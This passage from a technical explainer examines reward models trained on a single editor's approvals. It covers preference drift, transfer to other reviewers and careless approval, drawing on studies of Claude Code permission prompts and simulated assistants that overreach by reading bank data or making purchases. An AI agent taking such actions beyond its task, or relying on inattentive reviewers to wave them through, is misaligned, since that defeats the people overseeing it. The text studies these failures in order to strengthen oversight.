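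Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, did use dates, in a study of star ratings of films. The film website MovieLens asked its members how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the person rated the film at least a day later. The researchers trained recommenders only on ratings entered before each guess, then compared the recommenders' predictions and the members' guesses with the later ratings. The recommenders' predictions correlated with the later ratings at 0.54 to 0.59, and the members' guesses at 0.69. When a member later rated two films differently, the recommenders had put them in the right order 64% to 67% of the time, and the member 72% of the time.

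So people's later ratings are hard to predict, even for the people themselves. The editor's decisions should be easier to predict because she and the model can both read the whole draft, while the members were guessing about films they hadn't watched. The recommenders also learned from millions of other people's ratings, so the study tested pooled models. They looked worse when Chen and colleagues used monthly snapshots that missed each member's latest ratings, which is the most useful detail for a team with one reviewer because it shows that even a few weeks of missing labels can make a difference.

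### People who rate again after weeks or months

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), experts scored business proposals that an AI system had written from patents, then scored some of them again about three months later. Of the repeated scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25.0% fell by one point.

Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts' judgement drifted. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. They don't report how many items the experts rescored, and all three percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. The rises and falls also nearly cancel, with an average change of only an eighth of a point. If the experts had become stricter or more generous overall, their scores would have moved mostly in one direction. Ordinary inconsistency would produce this mix of rises and falls, and so would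 a change in how much weight the experts gave to different qualities.

In a larger study, *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure was 69.6% when changes of at least one point were counted.

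A three-point move on a seven-point scale is large, so some people's preferences probably did change within two weeks. However, the 17.5% includes ordinary inconsistency. Li and colleagues left out delayed or cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings move when nothing happens. Participants also chose preferences they expected the event to affect, such as what they like to eat or how they like to plan. An editor's view of what makes a good email is probably steadier, apart from sudden changes after something goes wrong.

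### Writing, listening and browsing over time

Three other studies follow behaviour over time, but they measure what people write or consume rather than whether a reviewer approves or rejects an AI system's output.

In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) present a system that updates a personalised language model as new text from the user arrives. To check whether recent text matters more than older text, they gave an ordinary language model samples of a person's earlier product reviews or scientific abstracts and measured how well it predicted that person's later ones. The table shows the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns the real text a higher probability.

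| Text given to the model | Product reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, most recent | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| Same person, random earlier | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| Same person, oldest | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| No text | 2.523 | 2.046 |
| Another person | 2.539 | 2.058 |

The most recent text helped most, and even the oldest text from the same person was better than text from someone else. For reviews, the oldest text gave about half the advantage that the most recent text had over another person's text. For abstracts, it gave only about 7% of that advantage, and the model did slightly better with no text.

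Xie and colleagues see this as evidence that preferences shift. Much of it could instead be a change of subject, since a researcher who switches fields writes different abstracts even if their taste in prose stays the same. For the editor, the equivalent would be a change in tasks.

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how a model decays if nobody updates it. Researchers at Spotify trained a recommender on listening histories up to the start of 2022 and tested how well it ranked what people played next. Ranking quality fell to 97.0% of its initial level after a week, about 92% after a month, 88% after a year and 69% after three years. About two thirds of the first year's loss came in the first month.

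A reward model for emails may well decay more slowly than the recommender because it can read a new email, whereas the recommender represents each track by an identification number and so can predict little about songs released after training. The recommender also learned from about 10,000 listeners together, so these figures don't show how much any one person changed.

The same study suggests that having a large amount of past data helps mainly with predicting the near future. A model trained on a random fifth of the histories had about 83% of the ranking quality of a model trained on all of them over the following week, but 96% over the following year.

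In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) classified 1,554 trajectories of interest on social media, each following one simulated user's interest in one category. Of these, 77% were reinforced (the user kept coming back to the interest), 13% were diminishing, 8% were emerging and 1% were bursty (a short spike).

These shares probably make people look more stable than they are. The data cover only 30 days. Each simulated user also combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, so when one person loses an interest, the others' activity can hide the change. Jiang and colleagues kept a long-term preference only if many separate actions supported it, which favours interests that last. Even so, about a fifth of the trajectories were growing or fading within a month.

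### Recent labels and stated changes

One remedy is to give recent labels more weight in training. A common choice is to halve the weight of a label after a fixed time $h$, called the half-life:

$$w = 2^{-a/h}$$

Here $a$ is the label's age. In the example with the new rule, four months of old decisions outweighed one month of new ones. With a half-life of one month, the four old months have a combined weight of 0.94, against 1 for the latest month, so the new decisions slightly outweigh the old ones. The drawback is that the other labels also count for less. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 labels are now equivalent to about 560 equally weighted ones, or about 330 with a half-life of two weeks.

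Xie and colleagues showed what can happen without such weights. They used film data to simulate users who first liked or disliked certain genres, then confirmed or reversed some of those preferences. A model fine-tuned on the whole history was right 78% of the time about confirmed preferences but only 51% of the time about reversed ones, which is no better than chance.

Discarding old data can also make predictions much worse. Li and colleagues tested language models on simulated users whose preferences had changed during six months of conversation. When they replaced the full history with the ten most recent messages, the best model's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. Recency is also a poor guide when the tasks are seasonal. If the festival takes place every December, labels from last December are more useful for sponsors' emails than labels from last week.

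If the editor knows her standard has changed, the easiest remedy is for her to write down the change. Li and colleagues gave two recent language models only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the change. Accuracy rose by 22 points for one model and 11 for the other. The editor could add a dated note such as "deadlines must include a date". The team could then search the log for approved emails that break the rule and correct or remove those labels. This won't catch changes she hasn't noticed.

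### Retraining on a schedule

Regular retraining deals with all three kinds of change, as long as new labels keep arriving. The Spotify researchers updated their recommender every six months. After a year, adding a random 20% of the new data had recovered 38% of the gain from full retraining. Choosing the 20% of histories whose effect on the model would be most similar to that of a sample of recent histories recovered 72%, but this selection takes about three times as much computation as a simpler method that recovered 55%.

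A team can easily retrain a model of one reviewer on a few thousand labels every month, so the main constraint is usually the editor's attention. Once the company starts sending high-scoring drafts automatically, she no longer reviews them, and the team can't tell from the log when the model has begun to score drafts too highly. She therefore needs to keep reviewing a random sample of the drafts that the model would approve. Even with 200 random reviews a month, it can take several months to detect a slow decline.

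### Relabelling old drafts

A fall in accuracy or in the approval rate doesn't show which of the three things changed. To find out, the team can mix old drafts in with new ones and have the editor review them again without seeing her earlier decisions. Since the old drafts are the same as before, a consistent shift in her decisions on them suggests that her standards have changed.

Suppose she reviews 100 drafts from the first month again. She approved 60 of them the first time and now approves 50, withdrawing 15 approvals and granting 5 new ones. If she were only inconsistent, the changes should go about equally in both directions. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then happen only about 4% of the time, so her standards have probably risen.

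The team can then have the updated assistant answer the same old requests, and have her review those drafts too. Comparing all the approval rates separates the three changes:

| What the editor reviews | Approval rate | Change from the row above | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-month drafts, original decisions | 60% | | |
| The same drafts, reviewed again now | 50% | −10 points | Standards |
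| New drafts answering the same old requests | 65% | +15 points | Outputs |
| New drafts answering this month's requests | 55% | −10 points | Tasks |

The overall approval rate has fallen by only five points, despite three larger changes. The old labels need correcting or a lower weight because the reviewer's standards have risen. If only the tasks had changed, the team could have kept every old label and asked her to review more emails from sponsors. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on each set of drafts would show which change reduces its accuracy the most.

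This takes a lot of reviewing. With 100 drafts in each row, the margin of error on a difference between two separate sets is about 14 points, so most of these changes would be hard to tell from chance. With 400 drafts it is about 7 points, but she would then have to do 800 extra reviews for the second and third rows alone, nearly as many as in the whole original log. She also needs to see each old request as it looked at the time, because a promise to reply "by Friday" makes no sense three months later. If she remembers that an email caused trouble, her new decision will partly reflect what happened after it was sent.

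## How well does the model predict other reviewers?

A reward model trained on the editor's decisions may not suit the colleague who reviews the assistant's drafts while she is on holiday. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test of this problem, using research ideas instead of emails. Language models wrote 2,000 ideas for 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers each rated all the ideas from −2 (strong dislike) to 2 (strong liking), and three AI systems rated them too. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores for 320 of the requests, then tested all five models on the other 80.

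The measure was pairwise accuracy among ideas for the same request, leaving out pairs the rater had scored equally. A matched test used the same rater's scores for training and testing, while an off-target test used one rater's scores for training and another's for testing.

| Whose ratings trained the model | Tested on PhD 1 | Tested on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.56% | 74.64% |
| PhD 2 | 74.67% | 79.96% |
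| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.11% | 61.96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.49% | 52.97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.44% | 45.81% |

The matched model was 5.3 points better than the model trained on the other PhD for PhD 2, but only 1.9 points better for PhD 1. Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gaps. The intervals for two comparisons between AI raters extended about 3 points either way. If the intervals here were similar, the 5.3-point gap would be real and the 1.9-point gap could be chance. The researchers also used the same 80 requests to choose which saved version of each model to keep, based on its own trainer's ratings, which gives the matched models a slight advantage.

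Each model seems to have learned mostly what the two researchers have in common. Suppose the researchers order a share $q$ of the pairs the same way, and on the remaining, disputed pairs a model matches its own trainer a share $b$ of the time. Its accuracy on the undisputed pairs is the same for both people, so:

$$\text{gap} = (1-q)(2b-1)$$

Gu and colleagues don't report $q$. If $q$ was 75%, PhD 2's model matched PhD 2 on about 61% of the disputed pairs, and PhD 1's model matched PhD 1 on about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If $q$ was 90%, the figures are 76% and 60%. Some disputes are slips by one of the researchers, which no model could predict, but the models still learned fairly little of what makes each person different.

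Both the matched and the off-target accuracies may also overstate how well a reward model would do in a case like the editor's. Each request had five ideas, apparently one from each of five language models of very different strength. A reward model could do well by recognising the strongest language model's writing, which both researchers probably liked. The editor's drafts all come from the same assistant, so her reward model can't use this shortcut.

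Models trained on the AI raters' scores did much worse on the two people, and one model did slightly worse than guessing. The set-up may explain part of this, because those models also read a literature review, and the AI raters' totals were sums of seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. But models trained on one AI rater's scores predicted other AI raters well. On Gemini's scores, the model trained on Haiku's scores reached 91.26%, compared with 91.90% for the model trained on Gemini's own. A team that tested transfer only on simulated reviewers could easily conclude that any reviewer's labels would work.

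### Writing ideas for one researcher

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from the small language model Qwen3-8B. The policy wrote eight ideas for every request. A second model rewrote each idea in plain words, so that persuasive wording wouldn't raise its score, and the reward model scored the rewritten version. Another model, the quality judge, deducted up to a point for each of five faults, such as misreporting earlier work or proposing something impractical. Ideas also lost points for bad formatting and excessive length. Training made the policy more likely to write the ideas that scored above the average of the eight.

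Each PhD researcher compared 30 ideas from their own policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. PhD 1 preferred the policy's idea 19 times and PhD 2 preferred it 17 times. Either result could be due to chance, since someone choosing at random would pick the policy's idea at least 19 times in about 10% of such tests and at least 17 times in about 29%.

A clear win over GPT-4.1 wouldn't have shown that a policy suited its own researcher in particular, because the other researcher's policy might have won just as often. Showing PhD 1 some ideas from PhD 2's policy would test this, but only the AI raters made this kind of comparison. They preferred the idea from their own policy in 128 of 180 cases.

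GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, also compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. It preferred the full system in 69 of 76 comparisons when the other version lacked the quality judge, 51 of 76 when it lacked the personal reward model, and 45 of 76 when it lacked the rewriting step. The last result could be chance. The personal reward model helped, but general quality checks unrelated to Terra's taste helped more. A team that trained its email assistant only on the editor's reward model would not have those checks.

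This is a small study of two people, who may well have similar backgrounds (an earlier pilot used two students from the researchers' own lab). The two participants rated ideas but didn't approve, reject or edit anything. Gu and colleagues split the data by request rather than by date, so the test doesn't cover changes over time.

### Larger groups of people

With more people and a simpler model, the personal part of each user's weights can disappear. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, studied PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences collected in five countries. They fitted a shared-feature model like those described earlier, built on the internal features of an existing reward model. Each user's weights were the sum of a shared part and a personal part.

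On both datasets, a random other user's weights predicted a user's new choices about as well as the user's own weights did. For synthetic users built to have opposite tastes, a user's own weights did 40 percentage points better than another user's. On Community Alignment, the shared part of the model raised accuracy from the original reward model's 64% to about 67%, and the improvement was just as large for 60 users whose choices were not used in training. Deleting the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The 200 users in this test had typically made about 225 comparisons each, and even the 37 with 250 or more showed no benefit from personal weights.

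People may still differ in ways the original reward model doesn't capture. It was trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' results suggest that such a model can lack the features on which people disagree. To check that they had enough data, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they added it directly to the reward model's features, so the check can't detect real preferences that those features don't capture. Gu and colleagues adjusted the language model itself for each person, which may be why they found somewhat larger differences.

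*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports an earlier test of transfer between groups. OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences in the new group, compared with 72.4% in the training groups. OpenAI also hired people who hadn't produced any training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labelers did.

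This often-cited result is reasonable evidence that a reward model trained on pooled labels generalises to new labelers. OpenAI had about 40 labelers, and each training set came from roughly 32 of them, so one person's quirks had little influence. But the editor's log contains only her own decisions, so nothing dilutes her quirks. OpenAI's labelers had also passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room, which would make their judgments more alike. Even so, pairs of labelers agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons.

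### Ten experts and a formula

People can also agree on something that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to compare 200 pairs of crystals using band structures, which are diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a crystal. For each pair, the experts chose which had the flatter band, a feature that sometimes goes with unusual behaviour such as superconductivity. The majority of the experts agreed with the researchers' formula for flatness on 83% of the pairs where both had a preference.

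On average, two experts agreed on 86.5% of comparisons. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than expected if each expert had been following the formula and making mistakes independently. For example, two such experts who each depart from the formula on 20% of comparisons should disagree on 32%.

That count isn't decisive, because some comparisons are harder than others and everyone makes more mistakes on the hard ones. When Okabe and colleagues simulated experts who shared no criterion but found the same comparisons hard, between 4% and 9% of the simulations also produced a count of at least 44. The size of the effect is better evidence. After the researchers sorted the comparisons by difficulty, real experts disagreed 7.5 points less than predicted. The simulated experts disagreed 3.6 points less on average and never reached 7.5 in 400 runs. On six comparisons, at least 80%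 of the real experts' votes went against the formula, while the simulations produced about 0.5 such cases on average.

The experts shared a criterion that the formula misses, though it may have come more from their instructions than from their expertise. When Okabe and colleagues collected labels for training, they told the experts that a flatter band was "ideally isolated from other bands", and the formula doesn't account for isolation. The 200 shared comparisons also came with written guidance. GPT-5.4 was given the same images and guidance, and it agreed with the experts in 25 of the 27 cases where their majority disagreed with the formula.

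Okabe and colleagues trained a reward model on the experts' pooled votes, so they didn't test whether a model trained on one expert's votes would predict those of the other nine. It probably would, given how much the experts agreed. For the magazine, this suggests that a page of guidance followed by both the editor and her colleague might improve transfer more than a larger log of her decisions.

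### The same ranking with different thresholds

Two reviewers can agree about which drafts are better and still make different decisions, because one is stricter. Suppose the editor and her colleague review the same 100 drafts and would rank them in the same order. If she approves the best 60 and he approves only the best 40, they agree on 80 drafts and disagree about the 20 ranked 41st to 60th.

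A reward model that has learned this ranking perfectly has 100% pairwise accuracy for both reviewers. With a cut-off set for the editor, it correctly predicts all of her decisions but only 80% of the other reviewer's. Predicting approval for only the 40 highest-ranked items fixes every mistake without retraining. The ordered model described earlier allows the same correction for approvals, edits and rejections.

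Now suppose that another colleague approves 60 drafts, just as the editor does, but they aren't all the same ones:

| | Both approve | Only the editor approves | Only the colleague approves | Neither approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter colleague | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Colleague with different taste | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Each colleague agrees with the editor on 80% of drafts, and kappa is 0.62 for the first and 0.58 for the second. These figures are too similar to show which problem the team has, but the team can tell from the direction of the disagreements. If nearly all of them go one way, the reviewers mainly differ in strictness, whereas no cut-off will fix disagreements that go both ways. Reviewers also make mistakes, so even a stricter colleague will occasionally approve something the editor rejected.

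Statisticians can separate strictness from ranking in real ratings with Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to a set of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. For each question about a comment, the model compares the chance of one answer with the chance of the next milder answer:

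$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how much hatefulness the question requires, $\alpha$ is how reluctant the rater is to give severe answers, and $\tau_k$ is the extra hatefulness needed to reach answer $k$. Raising $\alpha$ makes severe answers less likely but doesn't change the order of the comments.

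Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted the model to ratings from nine AI systems and compared the result with the human scale. The two scales ranked the comments in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.916), but the AI systems needed much stronger evidence to label a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. This is a real case of similar rankings with different thresholds, but it compares a group of AI systems with a group of people, so it doesn't show how often two individual reviewers differ this way. The model also assumes that each rater's strictness is a single number, so it wouldn't fit a reviewer who is strict about fees and relaxed about tone.

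### Business ideas and other people's scores

Experts also differ in how strictly they judge quality. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score about 300 product ideas on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. The experts' average scores differed a lot, and their exact scores often agreed no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.48 for market size among experts in language technology but was −0.28 for technical validity among materials chemists.

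Agreement was higher when Hirota and colleagues compared which ideas each expert had scored above their own median. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas that both experts scored above their median divided by the number that at least one of them did. They conclude that the experts have a shared sense of which ideas are stronger but use the scale differently. That is plausible, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. Alpha is zero for chance agreement, while two people who each pick half the ideas at random have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. Some of the reported similarities are as high as 0.71, but others are 0.33 and 0.42, which is little or no better than chance.

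Hirota and colleagues then gave language models up to nine scored examples and asked them to predict an expert's scores for new ideas. The examples came either from the same expert or from a mixture of other experts. In most cases, the expert's own examples led to better predictions of the exact scores. The next table shows how much the model's top half of the ideas overlapped with the expert's when the model had nine examples. How strictly an expert scores doesn't affect this measure. Random selection would give an overlap of about 50%.

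| Quality | Examples from other experts | Examples from the same expert |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| Technical validity | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Innovativeness | 68.1% | 56.0% |
| Competitive advantage | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Need validity | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Market size | 48.6% | 66.7% |

The average is about 58% with other experts' examples and 62% with the expert's own. The benefit depends heavily on the quality being judged. Other experts' examples were no better than random selection for technical validity and market size, but clearly better than the expert's own for innovativeness.

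One case in the study may show a difference in strictness. The idea was to apply a patented software-customisation method to electronic medical records. The expert rated it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The model given that expert's other scores also rated it 2, but the model given other experts' scores rated it 4. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to different thresholds for innovation. But the models also described the idea differently, the first as a known use in healthcare and the second as a plausible but non-obvious extension of the patent.

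This study put examples in the prompt instead of training a model on an expert's scores. Its comparison was with a mixture of experts, whose standards may contradict each other, so a single colleague's examples could work better or worse than the mixture. Still, the average difference of four points is close to the gaps of 1.9 and 5.3 points that Gu and colleagues found for rankings. If the editor and her colleague are like these experts, much of their disagreement may come from a difference in strictness, which a few dozen of his decisions would be enough to correct.

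### What one reviewer's labels can guarantee

Theory offers no guarantee for a model trained on one person. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's average loss on the collected labels can be from its average loss across a whole population. They cap the loss so that it always lies between 0 and 1. With $m$ people who each give $n$ labels, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

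$$|L_{\text{population}} - L_{\text{labels}}| \leq \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's items, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more labels from each person increases $n$, which shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Only adding more people reduces the second term's effect, because the whole limit gets smaller as $m$ grows.

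For one reviewer and 95% confidence, $m$ is 1 and $g$ is 3.69. Even if both variances were zero, the limit would be 2 × 3.69 / 3, or about 2.46. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart, so this limit gives no information. At least three people are needed to bring it below 1. Suppose the average loss typically varies by 0.1 from person to person, so that $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01. With unlimited labels from each person, the limit is 0.27 for 10 people and 0.04 for 100.

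The formula applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the labels. Barreto and colleagues also give a version for a model selected from many candidates during training, and that limit is even looser.

A model of one person may still work on others. PhD 2's model lost only about five points when Gu and colleagues tested it on PhD 1. A limit of this kind has to hold for every possible population, including one where the reviewer is the only person with that taste. It also assumes that the people are a random sample, but the magazine hired both the editor and her colleague, and they have probably picked up some of each other's habits.

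The formula does help in deciding whose labels to collect. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a different person. If the company wanted to predict what editors in general would approve, 1,000 labels from 100 editors would be much more useful than 1,000 from one. To predict this colleague's decisions, it should collect some of them.

### When another reviewer is likely to agree

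Transfer works best when reviewers judge something they can all see in the output and agree on what they're looking for. Two of Okabe and colleagues' experts, who were all looking for flat bands, agreed on 86.5% of comparisons. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people chose the better image for a given prompt, and two of them agreed on 83.8% of the pairs where neither called a tie. When ties were counted as a third answer, kappa was only 0.49. OpenAI's labelers, who judged tasks ranging from brainstorming to summaries, agreed less often.

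A reviewer's preferences about length, format and level of detail are less likely to transfer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These figures count a pair if any of its annotators disagreed, so two particular people would disagree less often. In a sample of the disagreements, differences in length played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Some requests were vague, so each response answered a different reasonable reading.

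The team won't be able to spot these cases from the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the majority labels from MultiPref. On average, it gave its preferred response a probability of 79% when the annotators had agreed and 80% when they had disagreed. A model trained on one reviewer's decisions is even less likely to detect a controversial draft, because its training data contains no disagreements between people.

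The team can therefore expect the editor's model to rank drafts reasonably well for a colleague who follows the same guidelines and reviews the same kind of email, but it shouldn't expect her cut-off to work for him. It should also be careful with drafts that differ mainly in style, and with rules that only one reviewer applies, such as the colleague's rule about mentioning the reduced fee.

A simple test is to have the editor and the other reviewer judge the same 200 new drafts without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose the model, using the editor's cut-off, correctly predicts 78% of her decisions and 66% of his. The team then estimates a new cut-off from 100 of his decisions, and the model correctly predicts 74% of the other 100. A difference in strictness accounts for about eight points of the 12-point gap. The remaining four are within the margin of error, which is about 9 points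 with 100 drafts.

The drafts they still disagree about are also worth reading. If most of them are deadline extensions that don't mention the fee, the team should ask the editor whether they should mention it. She may say that her colleague is right and that she has been forgetting it for years. In that case, her logged approvals of such drafts were mistakes, and the team should correct those labels before training on them again.

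## When does an approval say little about the reviewer's judgement?

An approval is good evidence of the editor's judgement only if she read the draft. If 80 drafts are waiting and she approves each after reading only the first line, the log will contain 80 approvals that look exactly like careful ones. Checking her consistency won't reveal this, because an editor who approves everything this way would approve it all again, and both her self-agreement and the estimated noise ceiling would be 100%.

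Most of the evidence on careless approval comes from programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands on the user's computer. These agents often ask permission before they act, so some programmers approve or reject dozens or hundreds of actions a day.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for tasks.

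If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reader would approve just as many, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. The figure for plans shows that users do object to some things, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does.

An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

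With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points, but the figure is hard to apply to one reviewer. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the figure could mean that everyone catches about one in seven or that one person in seven catches them all. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different testers, so it doesn't directly show one person's attention fading. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they are at work. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so an independent repeat would be useful.

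### Does the same person become less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient generally.

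Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because a reviewer has less to comment on when a change is good. Since 28% of the reviewers became less likely to approve changes, a team can't assume that its own reviewer has become lax.

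Some programmers say they approve permission requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

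Reviewers who check one kind of output carefully don't necessarily check another kind as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. So an editor who reads every email closely might still approve calendar invitations without reading them closely.

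Careful reading also doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts of this kind in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. It gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The email equivalent would be approving a message without being able to open its attachment.

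People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. They had good reason to keep reading the prompts, which were few and in plain language, and more than a third of which were objectionable. Even so, the block rate ranged from 12% for a call to the airport to 79% for a public post about the trip. The share of bad items that a reviewer catches depends on the items and the workload, so a team has to measure its own reviewer's rate.

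### What 970 approvals teach a reward model

Suppose the magazine's assistant starts taking small actions, such as filing attachments and sending calendar invitations, and the editor approves 970 out of 1,000. A model that always predicts "approve" would be 97% accurate. The log has only 30 rejections to learn from, and if the team sets aside a fifth of it for testing, the test set will contain about six of them. If a model catches four of those six, its catch rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%, which is too wide to tell a poor model from an excellent one.

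Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, such as forwarding a contributor's bank details to the wrong person, and that the editor caught 13.6% of them, the same share as Anthropic's testers. About three of the 20 are then recorded in the training data as rejections and about 17 as approvals. The other 27 rejections were for milder reasons, such as an invitation to a meeting that she had since cancelled.

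Before the reviewer decides, an action has a 2% chance of being harmful. Of the 970 actions she approved, 17 (1.8%) were harmful, so her approval provides almost no information about harm. Of the 30 she rejected, 3 (10%) were harmful.

This is called asymmetric label noise, where one kind of mistake is much more common than the other. The editor approves 17 of 20 harmful actions but rejects only 27 of 980 harmless ones. With the 20% slip rate discussed earlier, the majority label was still right, but here the majority label for a harmful action is "approve". Training on ten times as many labels would only make the model predict her approval of such actions with more confidence. The model would predict her clicks correctly, but a team that used it to approve actions automatically would repeat her oversights.

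The reviewer's errors may also depend on the item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) analyses this harder case. If the reviewer mostly misses problems near the end of long messages, the reward model can learn that long messages are safe.

### Correcting for missed problems

The related field of positive-unlabelled learning deals with data in which only some of the positive examples have labels. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that an unlabelled example may be a true negative or a positive that nobody selected for labelling. In the editor's log, the positives are the harmful actions and the labels are her rejections, so an approved action may be harmless or a harmful one that she missed.

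Suppose the team considers only her rejections of harmful actions, which it can identify if she recorded her reasons. If she catches every harmful action with the same probability $c$, then, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, the team can convert one probability into the other:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{rejected as harmful} \mid x)}{c}$$

With $c$ at 0.136, even an obviously harmful action has only a 13.6% chance of rejection. A team that blocks actions when the model predicts a rejection probability above 50% would therefore never block anything. To block actions that are more likely than not to be harmful, it would need a cut-off of 6.8%.

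We can't calculate $c$, the share of harmful actions the editor catches, from the log alone. If she rejected three harmful actions, there may have been 20, of which she caught 15%, or only three, all of which she caught.

The team can estimate the reviewer's catch rate, $c$, by writing actions with known faults and mixing them in with the real ones. The software never carries out these planted actions. If she stops 25 out of 100, the estimate of $c$ is 25%, with a confidence interval of about 17% to 35%. If she stops five out of 20, the estimate is the same, but the interval is about 9% to 49%. Planting actions early and late in her sessions would also show whether her catch rate falls as she works.

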